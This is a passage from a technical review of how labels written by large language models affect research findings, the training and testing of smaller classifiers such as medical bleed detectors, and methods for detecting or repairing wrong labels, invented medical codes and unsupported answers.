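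The other datasets gave better results. GPT-5.5 with worked examples closely reproduced a trend in how often news articles conveyed a political threat, although Llama and Mistral exaggerated it. For negative campaign advertisements, the best language models and RoBERTa all came close to the difference between incumbents and challengers found with human labels. A newer model can therefore get the finding right on one task and reverse it on another, and a researcher without human labels couldn't tell which had happened.

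Agreement between language models is weak evidence that they are right when they have learned from similar data. Yang and Wang recommend a common safeguard, repeating an analysis with several strong models. This would have exposed the problem in the Russian television study, but for the tweets it would have given false reassurance, because the models agreed on the wrong sign. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the models' errors overlapped. Of the tweets that at least one of two language models mislabelled, both mislabelled 52% on average, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. The five best combinations all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, a tenth of the total, and RoBERTa labelled 182 of those correctly.

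### Is the danger overstated?

The main criticism of Baumann and colleagues is that they treat human labels as the truth. In the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card points out that a strong model may be more reliable than the students or online workers who produced some of the original labels. If so, some of the "false positives" could be real differences hidden by noise in the human labels. Card also suggests that some of the "missed" differences may never have existed, because the original researchers may have selected their own results.

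Timoneda and Vallejo Vera make a related criticism of an earlier study that found language models less stable than people. They point out that it compared several models with a single pool of online workers, and that several pools of people, trained in different ways, might also have disagreed. This is fair, but it doesn't make the models' estimates reliable. If two sets of labels give estimates of the same effect with opposite signs, at least one set is wrong, whether people or models produced it.

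Card objects that just over half of the hypotheses came from splitting the texts in ways that had no basis in the original data, such as by whether a text contains a certain word. That word can influence the model's label, which would link the model's errors to the groups. Card would have preferred more random splits, where no true difference can exist. But random splits would make almost any model look safe. A model's errors can't depend on a grouping that has nothing to do with the text, so about 5% of tests would be significant by chance, whatever the quality of the labels. The errors that matter occur when wording differs between groups, as it does between political parties and between texts with and without the word "Trump".

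Criticism of the 5% significance threshold is better founded. If the human labels give a result just on one side of the threshold and the model's labels give one just on the other, the study records a wrong conclusion, even though the two estimates may be nearly identical. Card attributes the high error rates near the threshold to this rather than to language models. The objection applies less to the rate of reversed differences, because both results have to be significant. For the best models, that rate was only 4% to 5%, which is well below "one in three" but still a concern for anyone who relies on a single study. Card nevertheless accepts the central finding that estimates vary widely with the choice of model and prompt, even when the models are fairly accurate.

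Bisbee and Spirling (2025) take a more relaxed view. In their slides, *No Big Deal*, they ask how much it matters if social scientists don't use the best available model, and whether they can correct for a weaker one's errors. According to Yang and Wang, they argue that weaker models remain useful if researchers properly describe the errors and how sensitive the results are to them. Doing so requires human labels for at least a sample of the texts. Baumann and colleagues tested several corrections that use such labels, with mixed results that a later section covers.

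Researchers can't correct for wrong labels until they have decided what the category means. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith) argues that researchers who use language models are tempted to skip this step. A human annotator told to find protests will ask whether a strike or a petition counts, but a model will label thousands of articles even if nobody has decided. Two models can then produce different protest counts because one includes strikes and the other doesn't, and more accurate labelling would not remove the difference.

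## How wrong labels damage the training and testing of other classifiers

Running a large language model on every document is expensive, so organisations often have one label a few thousand examples and then train a smaller classifier on them for daily use. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated the time and money needed at a Taiwanese hospital group to recognise when a radiology report rules a finding out, as in "no evidence of dissection". GPT-5.3 Chat needed 35 minutes and $21.80 for 1,200 reports, while ALBERT, a small classifier, needed under a minute and one cent. Labelling 4,200 training reports by hand would have taken an expert 63 to 126 hours, compared with 6 to 12 hours of work on a prompt and about $77 in computing costs to label them with a language model.

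Hospitals also need labels to test the systems they buy. A program that looks for bleeding in head scans may process tens of thousands of scans a year, too many for radiologists to check again. But radiologists have already written a report on each scan, so a language model can read the reports and record which ones describe a bleed. The hospital then compares the program's output with those labels.

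A wrong label in the training data can change what a classifier does. A wrong label in the test data changes only the classifier's score, but a hospital may use that score to decide whether to keep the system.

### Random and patterned errors

A classifier estimates how likely each label is for texts of a given kind, so one wrong label among many similar texts has little effect. Suppose someone flips a share *η* of all yes/no labels at random. If the true share of "yes" among texts of some kind is *p*, the share in the training data is

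$$\tilde p = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p$$

As long as *η* is below one half, $\tilde p$ is above one half exactly when *p* is. With enough data, a classifier that picks the more likely label therefore makes the same choices as it would with perfect labels. It needs more data to do so because the factor 1 − 2*η* shrinks the difference between the two labels' probabilities.

Patterned errors depend on what the text says. If a language model labels reports of scalp bruising as bleeding inside the skull, most of the training examples about scalp bruises are mislabeled, and the classifier learns to repeat the mistake, with more confidence as more of these examples are added.

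*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o-mini's labelling errors with an equal number of artificial errors in several collections of items. In one version of each collection, the artificial errors were spread evenly over all the wrong categories. In another, all mislabelled items from the same category were given the same wrong label. The classifier, GraphSAGE, also uses links between items, such as citations.

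| Collection | Wrong labels | Accuracy with correct labels | Errors spread evenly | Errors in one other category | GPT-4o-mini's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History books, 12 categories | 32% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| Products, 44 categories | 30% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 76.0% | 65.5% |
| Children's books, 24 categories | 58% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 12.0% | 39.2% |
| Research papers, 7 categories | 31% | 87.0% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 70.3% |

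Accuracy fell by less than one point when nearly a third of the history books were mislabelled at random, but by 17 points when the errors were GPT-4o-mini's. The model filed *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World", and the same association between Islam and the Middle East would misplace many other books about the religion.

The children's books show why the pattern of errors matters more than their number. When 58% of labels are wrong but spread over 23 categories, the correct category keeps 42% of the items and each wrong one gets about 2.5%, so the correct category is still by far the most common. When all the errors go to one category, it outnumbers the correct one and accuracy collapses. Random errors did more damage to the research papers, perhaps because that collection has only about 3,000 items, which gave the errors less chance to average out.

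Links between items can spread a wrong label to its neighbours, so these figures may not apply to classifiers that use only text. An older study of BERT, a small language model that developers often adapt for classification, suggests the same conclusion. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022), accuracy fell by only about 10% after 70% of labels were replaced at random, but by up to 35% on a Hausa dataset where an automatic method had got half the labels wrong.

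### Small classifiers trained on model-written labels

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained RoBERTa on film reviews, product descriptions, political manifestos and offensive tweets, using either human labels or labels from one of two small Qwen2.5 models, with three and seven billion parameters. They repeated each training run five times. They also tried two ways of replacing suspicious labels from the larger model with human ones. The table gives average accuracy.

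| Source of training labels | Film reviews | Products | Manifestos | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.8% | 96.3% | 83.6% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.3% | 66.1% | 66.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.0% | 92.7% | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, entropy filtering | 93.3% | 91.8% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ensemble | 93.5% | 95.1% | 81.6% | 89.2% |

For film reviews, the source of the labels hardly mattered. For manifestos, training RoBERTa classifiers on the 7B Qwen model's labels lowered their accuracy by 12 points and their macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.61. Macro-F1 fell further than accuracy because the damage was concentrated in the rare categories, where both Qwen and the classifiers did worst.

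The results also became less stable. With human labels, 82% of the manifesto texts got the same label in all five runs, compared with 30% with the 7B model's labels. An organisation that retrains its classifier could therefore change the labels of many documents even if the documents and categories stayed the same.

Lu and Smith also found that accuracy levelled off early as they added more model-written labels. They explain this by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts:

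$$\text{error} \approx KL(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\left[KL(P_S \,\|\, \hat P)\right]$$

*P* is the true probability of each label given the text, *P_S* is the probability with which the language model assigns it, and $\hat P$ is what the small classifier learns. *KL* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. More training data brings $\hat P$ closer to *P_S* but does not change the distance between *P_S* and *P*.

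Entropy filtering looks for labels about which the language model was unsure. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the categories:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)$$

Lu and Smith ranked the texts by entropy and replaced the labels of the top 5% or 25% with human labels. Accuracy fell on three of the four tasks, although macro-F1 rose by two points for manifestos and five for tweets. One likely reason is that confident mistakes have low entropy, so this method leaves them in place. Casanova and colleagues' models, for example, stayed confident even when they applied the wrong definition.

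In the ensemble method, the model labeled each text several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. If the label changed, Lu and Smith replaced it with a human one. This recovered between 57% and 84% of the lost accuracy, and the share of manifesto texts with a stable label returned to 82%. Lu and Smith describe both repairs as recovering 60–75% of the gap without making training more stable. Their results are worse than this description for entropy filtering and better for the ensemble on manifestos. Some of the gain comes from having more human labels, and each text requires several calls to the model.

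### Newer models as a source of labels

The small Qwen2.5 models are now well behind the best models. Weng and colleagues found much less damage when they used GPT-5.3 Chat, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus to label reports for training three small classifiers. With up to 840 training reports, classifiers trained on model-written labels had an F1 score 0.042 lower on average than those trained on human labels. With 1,260 to 4,200 reports, the average gap was 0.022. The gap narrowed with more data but didn't close, as Lu and Smith's formula would predict.

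A better labelling model did not reliably produce a better classifier. GPT-5.3 Chat scored an F1 of 0.974 on the task itself, ahead of Gemma 4 (0.957) and Qwen3.6-Plus (0.950), but classifiers trained on its labels were not significantly better than those trained on the other models' labels.

Weng and colleagues examined 29 keywords that ALBERT classified correctly after training on human labels but incorrectly after training on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat. GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same mistake on 13 of them. ALBERT had not been trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels for those reports, so it had probably learned the general pattern behind these mistakes.

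GPT-5.3 Chat was right in the other 16 cases, four of which involved terse notes such as "Dense MCA sign: No". The problem was larger for BERT, which recognised 97% of such negations after training on human labels but 66% after training on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels. GPT-5.3 Chat itself recognised 97%. A smaller classifier can therefore fail to learn an unusual wording from a language model's labels even when the language model handles that wording well.

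The 0.022 gap in F1 may be slightly too large, because the same person wrote most of the human labels for both training and testing. Classifiers trained on those labels could also learn that person's conventions. A second annotator agreed closely with the first, which limits the effect, but the gap is also small.

Earlier work was more favourable to model-written labels. Pangakis and Wolken (2024) found that classifiers trained on them performed about as well as those trained on human labels. *Assessing GPT as a Weak Oracle for Annotating Radiological Studies* (2025) reported that classifiers trained on GPT's labels for 42,605 Spanish scan reports clearly outperformed ones trained on a limited number of expert labels. This is compatible with Weng and colleagues' result, because they compared equal numbers of labels. A hospital usually has to choose between a few hundred expert labels and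 tens of thousands from a model, and the larger set can produce a better classifier despite its errors.

### How a perfect classifier fails a test

Suppose a program detects every bleed and never raises a false alarm. A hospital tests it on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a bleed, against labels with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Labelled "bleed" | Labelled "no bleed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
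| Bleed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No bleed | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The program correctly reports no bleed for the 45 healthy patients wrongly labelled as having one, but the test counts each of these reports as a miss. The program's apparent sensitivity is 90/135, or 67%, and its apparent specificity is 855/865, or 99%. A perfect program therefore appears to miss a third of all bleeds, though it seems to raise few false alarms.

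If half the patients have a bleed, the same labelling method gives 450 correct positive labels and 25 false ones, so the apparent sensitivity is 450/475, or 95%. Two hospitals using the same program and labelling model could reach opposite conclusions about the program because one treats more emergencies.

For a perfect classifier, apparent sensitivity equals the precision of the labels. If *r* is that precision, and the classifier's errors are independent of the labels' errors, a classifier with sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp* has an apparent sensitivity of

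$$r\cdot Se + (1-r)(1-Sp)$$

A good classifier with 95% for both would score 65% in the first hospital.

In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated sets of 10,000 patients with a prevalence of 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%, and varied the labels' sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 100%. At 10% prevalence, labels that caught every case but had 90% specificity reduced a perfect classifier's apparent sensitivity to about 53%. At 90% prevalence, labels with perfect specificity but 90% sensitivity reduced its apparent specificity to about 53%.

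Chavoshi and colleagues also ran 5,000 random trials for each combination of settings. For a classifier with 95% sensitivity and specificity at 10% prevalence, every trial underestimated its sensitivity once the labels' specificity fell below 95%, and testing more patients would not have corrected this. They recommend that prompts for rare findings favour specificity, because raising the labels' specificity from 90% to 100% narrowed the possible error in apparent sensitivity by up to 24 points, compared with 6 points for the same improvement in the labels' sensitivity.

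### When the classifier and the labels share mistakes

The random trials assumed that the classifier and the labelling model make mistakes independently. Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated the extremes. In the first hospital, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and specificity raises 45 false alarms, and the labels include 45 false positives. The classifier scores 100% if these are the same 45 patients and it misses only patients whom the labels also missed, but 63% if the two sets of mistakes never overlap.

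Training and test labels are likely to share mistakes when the same language model wrote both, as at eBay. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, warns of a similar effect with human diagnoses, where a model can look accurate because it reproduces a historical bias against a group of patients. Having people write the test labels helps less if they see a model's suggestions first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), showing people these suggestions also raised the model's measured performance.

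Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, tested a commercial bleed detector on 29,766 head scans. Nine language models labelled the radiologists' reports. The researchers scored the detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The same detector output scored 0.522 against GPT-4o's labels and 0.571 against a majority vote of all nine models.

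Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is more reliable than one. The higher score doesn't establish this, because it measures agreement with the detector, which also makes mistakes. When two radiologists checked a sample of the reports, GPT-4o was one of the two best models at separating positive from negative ones, yet its labels gave the detector its lowest score. The radiologists who wrote the reports could also see the detector's results, which may have made the reports agree with it more often.

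Voting could not remove errors that most of the models shared. The prompt specified only that the bleeding should be "intracranial", and the models often labelled scalp bruises as positive. It also required a label of true or false, but 14% of the reports the radiologists checked, such as those that noted only "no change", were too ambiguous or incomplete to support either label.

About 5% of the scans in this study were positive. At that prevalence, a perfect detector graded with the labels from the example above would appear to find 49% of bleeds. Ruling out such an effect requires testing the labelling model on many cases. Cohen-Addad, Salastekar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to evaluate a bleed detector on 52,719 reports, after testing the prompt on 100. Even if all 100 had been negative and GPT-4o had labelled every one correctly, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly have been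 as high as 3%. At 5% prevalence, that rate alone would make a perfect detector appear to find 64% of bleeds.

### A benchmark with model-written answers

*MedCalc-Bench* tests whether language models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from written case reports. The developers used GPT-3.5 to match patients with scores and GPT-4 to extract the values, and a program then calculated the answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to recalculate the 1,047 test answers without access to the originals, and found that about 27% of the originals were probably wrong.

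Most of these answers are numbers, but the errors are similar to those in labels. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a physiologically impossible value. For 66 patients, the new answer was that the score could not be calculated, often because the record lacked the necessary information or the score didn't suit the patient. Training on the original answers would reward a model for giving a number in these cases, but not for abstaining.

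Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one on the original answers and one on the new ones. The first was 62.6% accurate and the second 71.4%. Both were graded against new answers produced by the same method as the second copy's training data, so part of the nine-point gap may exist because the second copy learned that method's quirks. The new answers were still better. When physicians calculated 50 heavily disputed scores themselves, they agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10.

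### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

Confident learning estimates which labels are wrong by comparing them with a classifier's predictions for texts that it was not trained on. It works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled texts into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four parts and have it predict the fifth, and repeat until every text has a prediction from a classifier that never received its label.
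2. For each category *j*, calculate a threshold *t_j*, the average probability that the classifiers gave to *j* for texts labelled *j*.
3. For each text, find the categories whose predicted probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the likely true label. If there are none, leave the text out of the count.
4. Count the texts for each combination of given label and likely true label. Where the two differ, the given label is suspect.
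5. Remove the suspect texts or have someone relabel them, and train the final classifier on the result.

In symbols, with *N_j* for the number of texts labelled *j*, the threshold is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{x\ \text{labelled}\ j}\hat p(j \mid x)$$

Separate thresholds allow for categories in which the classifier is generally less confident. A fixed cut-off of 50% would treat them all alike.

Confident learning works well on random errors. If one refund request among hundreds is labelled "praise", classifiers trained on the others will predict "refund" and expose the error. Patterned errors are harder to find. If a language model labelled nearly all scalp bruises as bleeds, each of the five classifiers learns this mistake from the four parts it trains on and predicts the same wrong labels for the fifth. Confident learning can therefore remove errors that would have had little effect on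 a classifier and leave the ones that do the most damage.

### When cleaning deletes correct labels

A rare correct label can look just like an error. Suppose 20 customer messages have the label "legal threat", all correctly. Fifteen mention a lawyer, and the classifiers give "legal threat" a probability of 0.8 for each. The other five are worded unusually ("my cousin at the county court will enjoy this"), and the classifiers give them 0.1 for "legal threat" and 0.9 for "complaint". The threshold for "legal threat" is

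$$t = \frac{15\times 0.8 + 5\times 0.1}{20} = 0.625$$

If the threshold for "complaint" is 0.88, all five unusual messages are flagged as suspected complaints. Removing them deletes a quarter of the threats and every example of the unusual wording. If someone cleans the test data in the same way, the results no longer show that the classifier misses these messages. A classifier that finds 15 of 20 threats has a sensitivity of 75%, but on the cleaned data it finds 15 of 15, which is 100%.

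Weng and colleagues' results suggest which cases are at risk. The terse negations that BERT missed made up 14% of the labelled phrases. Negation within a word, as in "nontumoral", made up 0.7%. None of the keywords in the test reports had this form, so a method that deleted every example of it would not have scored lower on the test.

Removing cases by vote has the same problem. Ye and colleagues kept a new answer only if at least four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was close. This excluded 160 of the 1,047 test cases, and they expect those 160 were among the hardest. The accuracies of 62.6% and 71.4% apply only to the other 887.

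### Training around the errors and relabelling

Another approach keeps every label but reduces the influence of those that the classifier finds implausible. The standard loss function in training, cross-entropy, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the label in the data. A label with a very low *p* has a strong influence on the classifier, which is useful if the label is right and harmful if it is wrong. One noise-robust alternative is

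$$L_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

This multiplies each label's influence by *p^q*. With *q* = 0.7, a label the classifier considers 90% likely keeps 93% of its influence, and one it considers 1% likely keeps 4%. The five unusual legal threats would stay in the training data but count for less, while wrong labels that follow a pattern the classifier has already learned would keep nearly their full weight.

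In tests run before language-model labels became common, methods for handling label errors did little to help BERT. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, the best method improved on ordinary training by less than 4% under random errors and less than 1.5% under errors from automatic labelling. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) cites an earlier study in which several such methods failed to raise BERT's best performance when the errors depended on the text.

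*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) combines several ways of handling wrong labels. GPT-4o labels every training text, and the texts where its label matches the existing one help to train a detector of wrong labels. GPT-4o then relabels the texts that the detector rejects, using the accepted ones as examples. Because some of the new labels will also be wrong, the final classifier uses a noise-robust loss. The method makes sense when the original labels came from people or from a different kind of system. If GPT-4o produced them, its new labels will mostly match the old ones, and the detector will learn to accept its systematic errors.

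Relabelling with several models is safer if they make different mistakes, but voting doesn't remove the mistakes they share, as happened with the scalp bruises. Running one model five times, as Ye and colleagues did, mainly protects against chance variation. The physicians still disagreed with 13 of the 50 new answers they checked. Some of these disputes had no single right answer, because the case report covered several weeks and the question didn't specify the day.

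## Checking labels against the permitted list and the source text

Software can catch some wrong labels without using a measure of the model's confidence. It can check whether a label is on the permitted list and whether the source text contains the evidence the model cites for it.

### Invented medical codes

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes from official lists. ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases, has more than 70,000 codes. A language model writes a code piece by piece, like any other text, so it can produce one that looks right but doesn't exist.

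Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, gave models the official description of a code and asked for the code. GPT-4, now long out of date, got 34% of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes right. Of its wrong codes, 18.5% did not exist, 12.7% existed but were too vague for billing, and 68.8% could be billed. Deleting every nonexistent code would have raised the share of correct codes only from 34% to 39%.

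Newer models still produce codes that don't exist. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), Born, Kambhatla and colleagues marked phrases in hospital discharge summaries and asked three models for each phrase's number in SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of clinical terms.

| Model | Codes that don't exist | Correct, all codes | Correct, without the non-existent codes |
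|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 30% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 45% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 39% | 48% |

Born and most of the team work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and a commercial system of the same kind supplied many of the reference labels. The accuracy figures may therefore be too low, but the share of non-existent codes doesn't depend on the reference labels.

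The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit, which software can calculate from the other digits. In most of the tests, this digit was wrong in more than 99% of the invented codes, so a program could have rejected those codes without consulting the catalogue.

Whether some codes count as errors depends on the list they are checked against. About 4% of the distinct codes were genuine but retired. Some belonged to extensions of the catalogue, such as those of Britain's National Health Service and the American company Kaiser Permanente. GPT-5.2 also gave codes from LOINC, a separate catalogue that covers laboratory tests. For the blood measurement MCV, one of its LOINC codes was correct and another stood for the maximum size of a tumour. A validity check therefore has to specify the edition and date of its list.

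### Mapping an invalid label to its nearest neighbour

The simplest repair replaces an invalid label with the permitted label most like it:

1. Calculate the similarity between the invalid label and every permitted one.
2. Select the permitted label with the highest similarity.
3. Accept it if the similarity is above a threshold. Otherwise reject the label, ask the model again or send the case to a person.

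One measure of similarity counts the single-character edits *d* that turn one label into the other, and divides by the length of the longer label:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

This kind of repair works well on misspellings. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset about an industrial coating process, gives the example of changing "Laser_PWR_Value" to "Laser_Power_Value", which scored 0.94 on its similarity measure. Cory and Küpper (2026), in *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, instead compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that the repair also recognises paraphrases. Golde, Jedema and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies*, had a person confirm each match when a model miscopied a category name. Only 0.6% of cases needed this, and all were minor typing errors.

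Similar spelling doesn't guarantee similar meaning, though. Suppose the list contains "refund-requested" and the model writes "refund-not-requested". The labels differ by four characters out of 20, so their similarity is 0.8, and a repair with a threshold of 0.75 would reverse the meaning. The risk is greater with medical codes, because a single digit can change the disease. The invalid code "E1.9" is one digit short of both E10.9 (type 1 diabetes) and E11.9 (type 2 diabetes), with a similarity of 0.8 to each. A program can refuse to choose when the two best matches are this close, but that wouldn't prevent the refund error. For codes, rejecting the label and asking the model again is safer.

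### Scoring only the permitted labels

A second method prevents invalid labels by never letting the model write freely. The program reads the probability that the model gives to each permitted label as its next output, and picks the highest. Kasa, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification*, used this to stop models from naming categories outside the set. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) also rescales the probabilities so that those of the permitted labels *L* add up to 1:

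$$P_L(\ell \mid x) = \frac{P(\ell \mid x)}{\sum_{k \in L} P(k \mid x)}$$

A model reading a patient's record might assign probabilities of 6% to "high", 3% to "medium" and 1% to "low", with the other 90% going to words that might begin a different answer, such as "Unclear". Rescaling the three figures to sum to 100% gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The recorded probability of high risk is then 60%, although the model was far more likely to write something that wasn't on the list. A pipeline that uses this method should also store the three labels' total probability before rescaling, which is 10% in this example.

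Labels of more than one token cause a further problem, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below 1, so long labels tend to score lower than short ones. Kasa and colleagues avoided this by renaming the labels to simple one-token words. The alternative is to adjust the scores for length, but the choice of adjustment can change which label is chosen.

### Constrained decoding

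Constrained decoding lets the model write its label but blocks every token that can't lead to a permitted one. At each step, software looks up which tokens may follow the text so far, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. If $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at step *t*, a permitted answer *Y* of *T* tokens ends up with the probability

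$$P_C(Y \mid x) = \frac{P(Y \mid x)}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t}$$

$Z_t$ is never greater than 1, so constrained decoding never makes a permitted answer less likely. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (*Constrained Decoding*, 2026) conclude from this that the method cannot reduce expected accuracy if the correct answer is permitted and the prompt and any prior reasoning stay the same.

Earlier studies found that strict output formats made models less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on a task of joining the last letters of several names. They attribute most of the loss to asking for a different format rather than to blocking tokens that break the format. On the letter task, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 72% when it had to reason inside a JSON field, though its results varied widely across prompts. It averaged 84% when it reasoned freely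 and a second model extracted the answer, and 87% when software also restricted that answer to four letters. Across the tests, ruling out impossible answers improved accuracy by up to 17.4%.

Making a model begin its reasoning with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%. In a labelling pipeline, it makes sense to let the model reason freely and constrain only the label.

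The guarantee is weak because a wrong permitted label can gain even more probability than the right one. Suppose the permitted labels are "billing error" and "account closure", and "account closure" is correct. The model gives "billing" a 50% probability as the first word and "account" 30%. After "billing", it would nearly always write "question" and gives "error" only 2%. After "account", it gives "closure" 90%.

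| Label | Model's own probability | Scoring whole labels | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing error | 1% | 4% | 62.5% |
| account closure | 27% | 96% | 37.5% |

Constrained decoding has made the correct label more likely. But a program that always takes the most likely token will now output the wrong label, "billing error", because it chose "billing" before the software blocked "question". Without the constraint, it would have output "billing question", which is also wrong, but any check against the permitted list would catch it.

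### What a valid label can hide

The constraint always allows a correct answer in the letter and mathematics tasks, but it may not in a classification task. If a record contains too little evidence and the list has no label for that, Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies. In the *FLARE* experiment, GPT-4 Turbo answered "None" to harmless texts, which was informative even though "None" was not a valid label. Constrained decoding would have made the model label each of those texts as manipulative.

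An invalid label is only a rough sign that nothing on the list fits. In Born and colleagues' tests without marked phrases, at least half of the phrases that most often led to invented codes had a real code that the models failed to produce. But a reviewer who sees an invalid code knows that something went wrong, which would not be apparent from a forced label.

*PhantomFill* (2026) tested this by asking models to fill in fields for which the input contained no evidence. When the format required a value, GPT-5.5 and all nine open models invented one every time. One model, asked about public reactions, reported "mixed" opinion and listed three themes from replies it had no evidence of. Even with an explicit option for missing evidence, the open models still invented values in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in 90%.

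*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found the same tendency in models that answer questions about videos. When the researchers removed the correct option, the models chose a wrong one with nearly the same confidence and gave "None of the above" very little probability. A label set still needs that option, but someone has to test whether the model uses it.

Sometimes the instructions cause the false label. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, includes a prompt for models that can't find a required value. If the field has a fixed list of values and no stated default, the model must enter the first value on the list. On a form with the options "approve", "refer" and "reject", a model following this rule would label every illegible application "approve".

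Claims of "zero hallucination" often mean only that every label is on the permitted list. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) distinguishes codes that don't exist from real codes that the record doesn't support. Yu's system, developed at a health-technology company, checks every code against a list, so it never outputs a nonexistent one. Its precision is 92% in the abstract and 88% in the introduction, so roughly one code in ten is still wrong.

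Training a model on the list has the same limit, because the model can learn which code belongs to each description and still choose a description that doesn't fit the patient. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* describes training on 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions, which raised exact matches from under 1% to 97%. After further training, the exact-match rate on real clinical notes was 69%.

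### Looking up the answer

A program can also take the value from an authoritative database instead of asking a model to produce it. For the veterans' contracts, a program could have used the contract number to fetch the value from USASpending, so the model would have had to find only the contract number. If the model gave the number of another real contract, the lookup would return an accurate value for the wrong contract, so the program should also compare a second detail, such as the supplier's name.

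A doctor's note rarely uses the official wording of a medical code, so a search engine first finds the most similar entries in the catalogue, and the model then picks one. Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, tested 33 models this way on 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions, using a primary care classification with about 1,300 categories. Most models almost never invented a code. The best F1 score was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for a program that always took the first search result and 0.43 for GPT-4o without the search.

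The search can fail before the model chooses a code. For 16% of the expressions, none of the first ten results was correct, and extending the list to 200 results reduced this only to 13%. The prompt allowed an empty answer in such cases, but the models seldom gave one, and they sometimes chose a code even for an unintelligible expression. About half of all wrong selections occurred when the results contained no correct code.

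In Born and colleagues' study, a lookup nearly eliminated invented codes but reduced accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 produced only one non-existent code, but its F1 fell from 61% to 23%. A score based on how much of the correctly coded text the model covered rose from 9% to 15%. The search offered only five candidates per phrase and compared each phrase with official names, which look nothing like abbreviations such as "MCV". The Brazilian search engine, by contrast, used 73,563 expressions, including acronyms and colloquial terms. Born and colleagues didn't try to optimise their search, so their result is stronger evidence against poor lookups than against lookups in general.

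### Matching a quotation to the source

To check support, a pipeline can require the model to quote the passage on which the label rests. *STaR-DRO* (2026), a method for labelling messages, requires each quotation to appear in the message word for word, without paraphrase, insertion or truncation. A program can then search for it:

1. Remove differences that don't matter, such as line breaks and the style of quotation marks, from both the quotation and the source.
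2. Search the source for the exact quotation.
3. If there is no exact match, look for the most similar passage and send close matches for further checking.
4. Reject the label, or at least the quotation, if nothing is close.

The search must use the original document, not an earlier model's summary of it.

An exact search catches quotations that the model made up, but it also rejects quotations with harmless changes, such as the corrected grammar in some of the pancreatic-cyst quotations. Accepting close matches avoids these rejections, but it can also let through a quotation that omits a word like "not" and so reverses the meaning of the source.

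### Testing whether the quotation supports the label

A quotation may be real but irrelevant to the label. A developer can check for this with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. The developer turns the label into a sentence, such as "The patient has bleeding inside the skull", and tests whether the quotation implies it. Kasa and colleagues use the same idea to assign labels, by testing each label in turn. Checking takes less computation because it tests only the label that the language model chose.

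A second language model can also check the labels, and it can follow more detailed instructions. Born and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to review the codes that software had attached to phrases in their test documents, and the model rejected 13% of the codes. Some rejections were clearly right. For example, the software had coded "he admitted" as a hospital admission and a patient who was "oriented x1" as fully aware of person, time and place.

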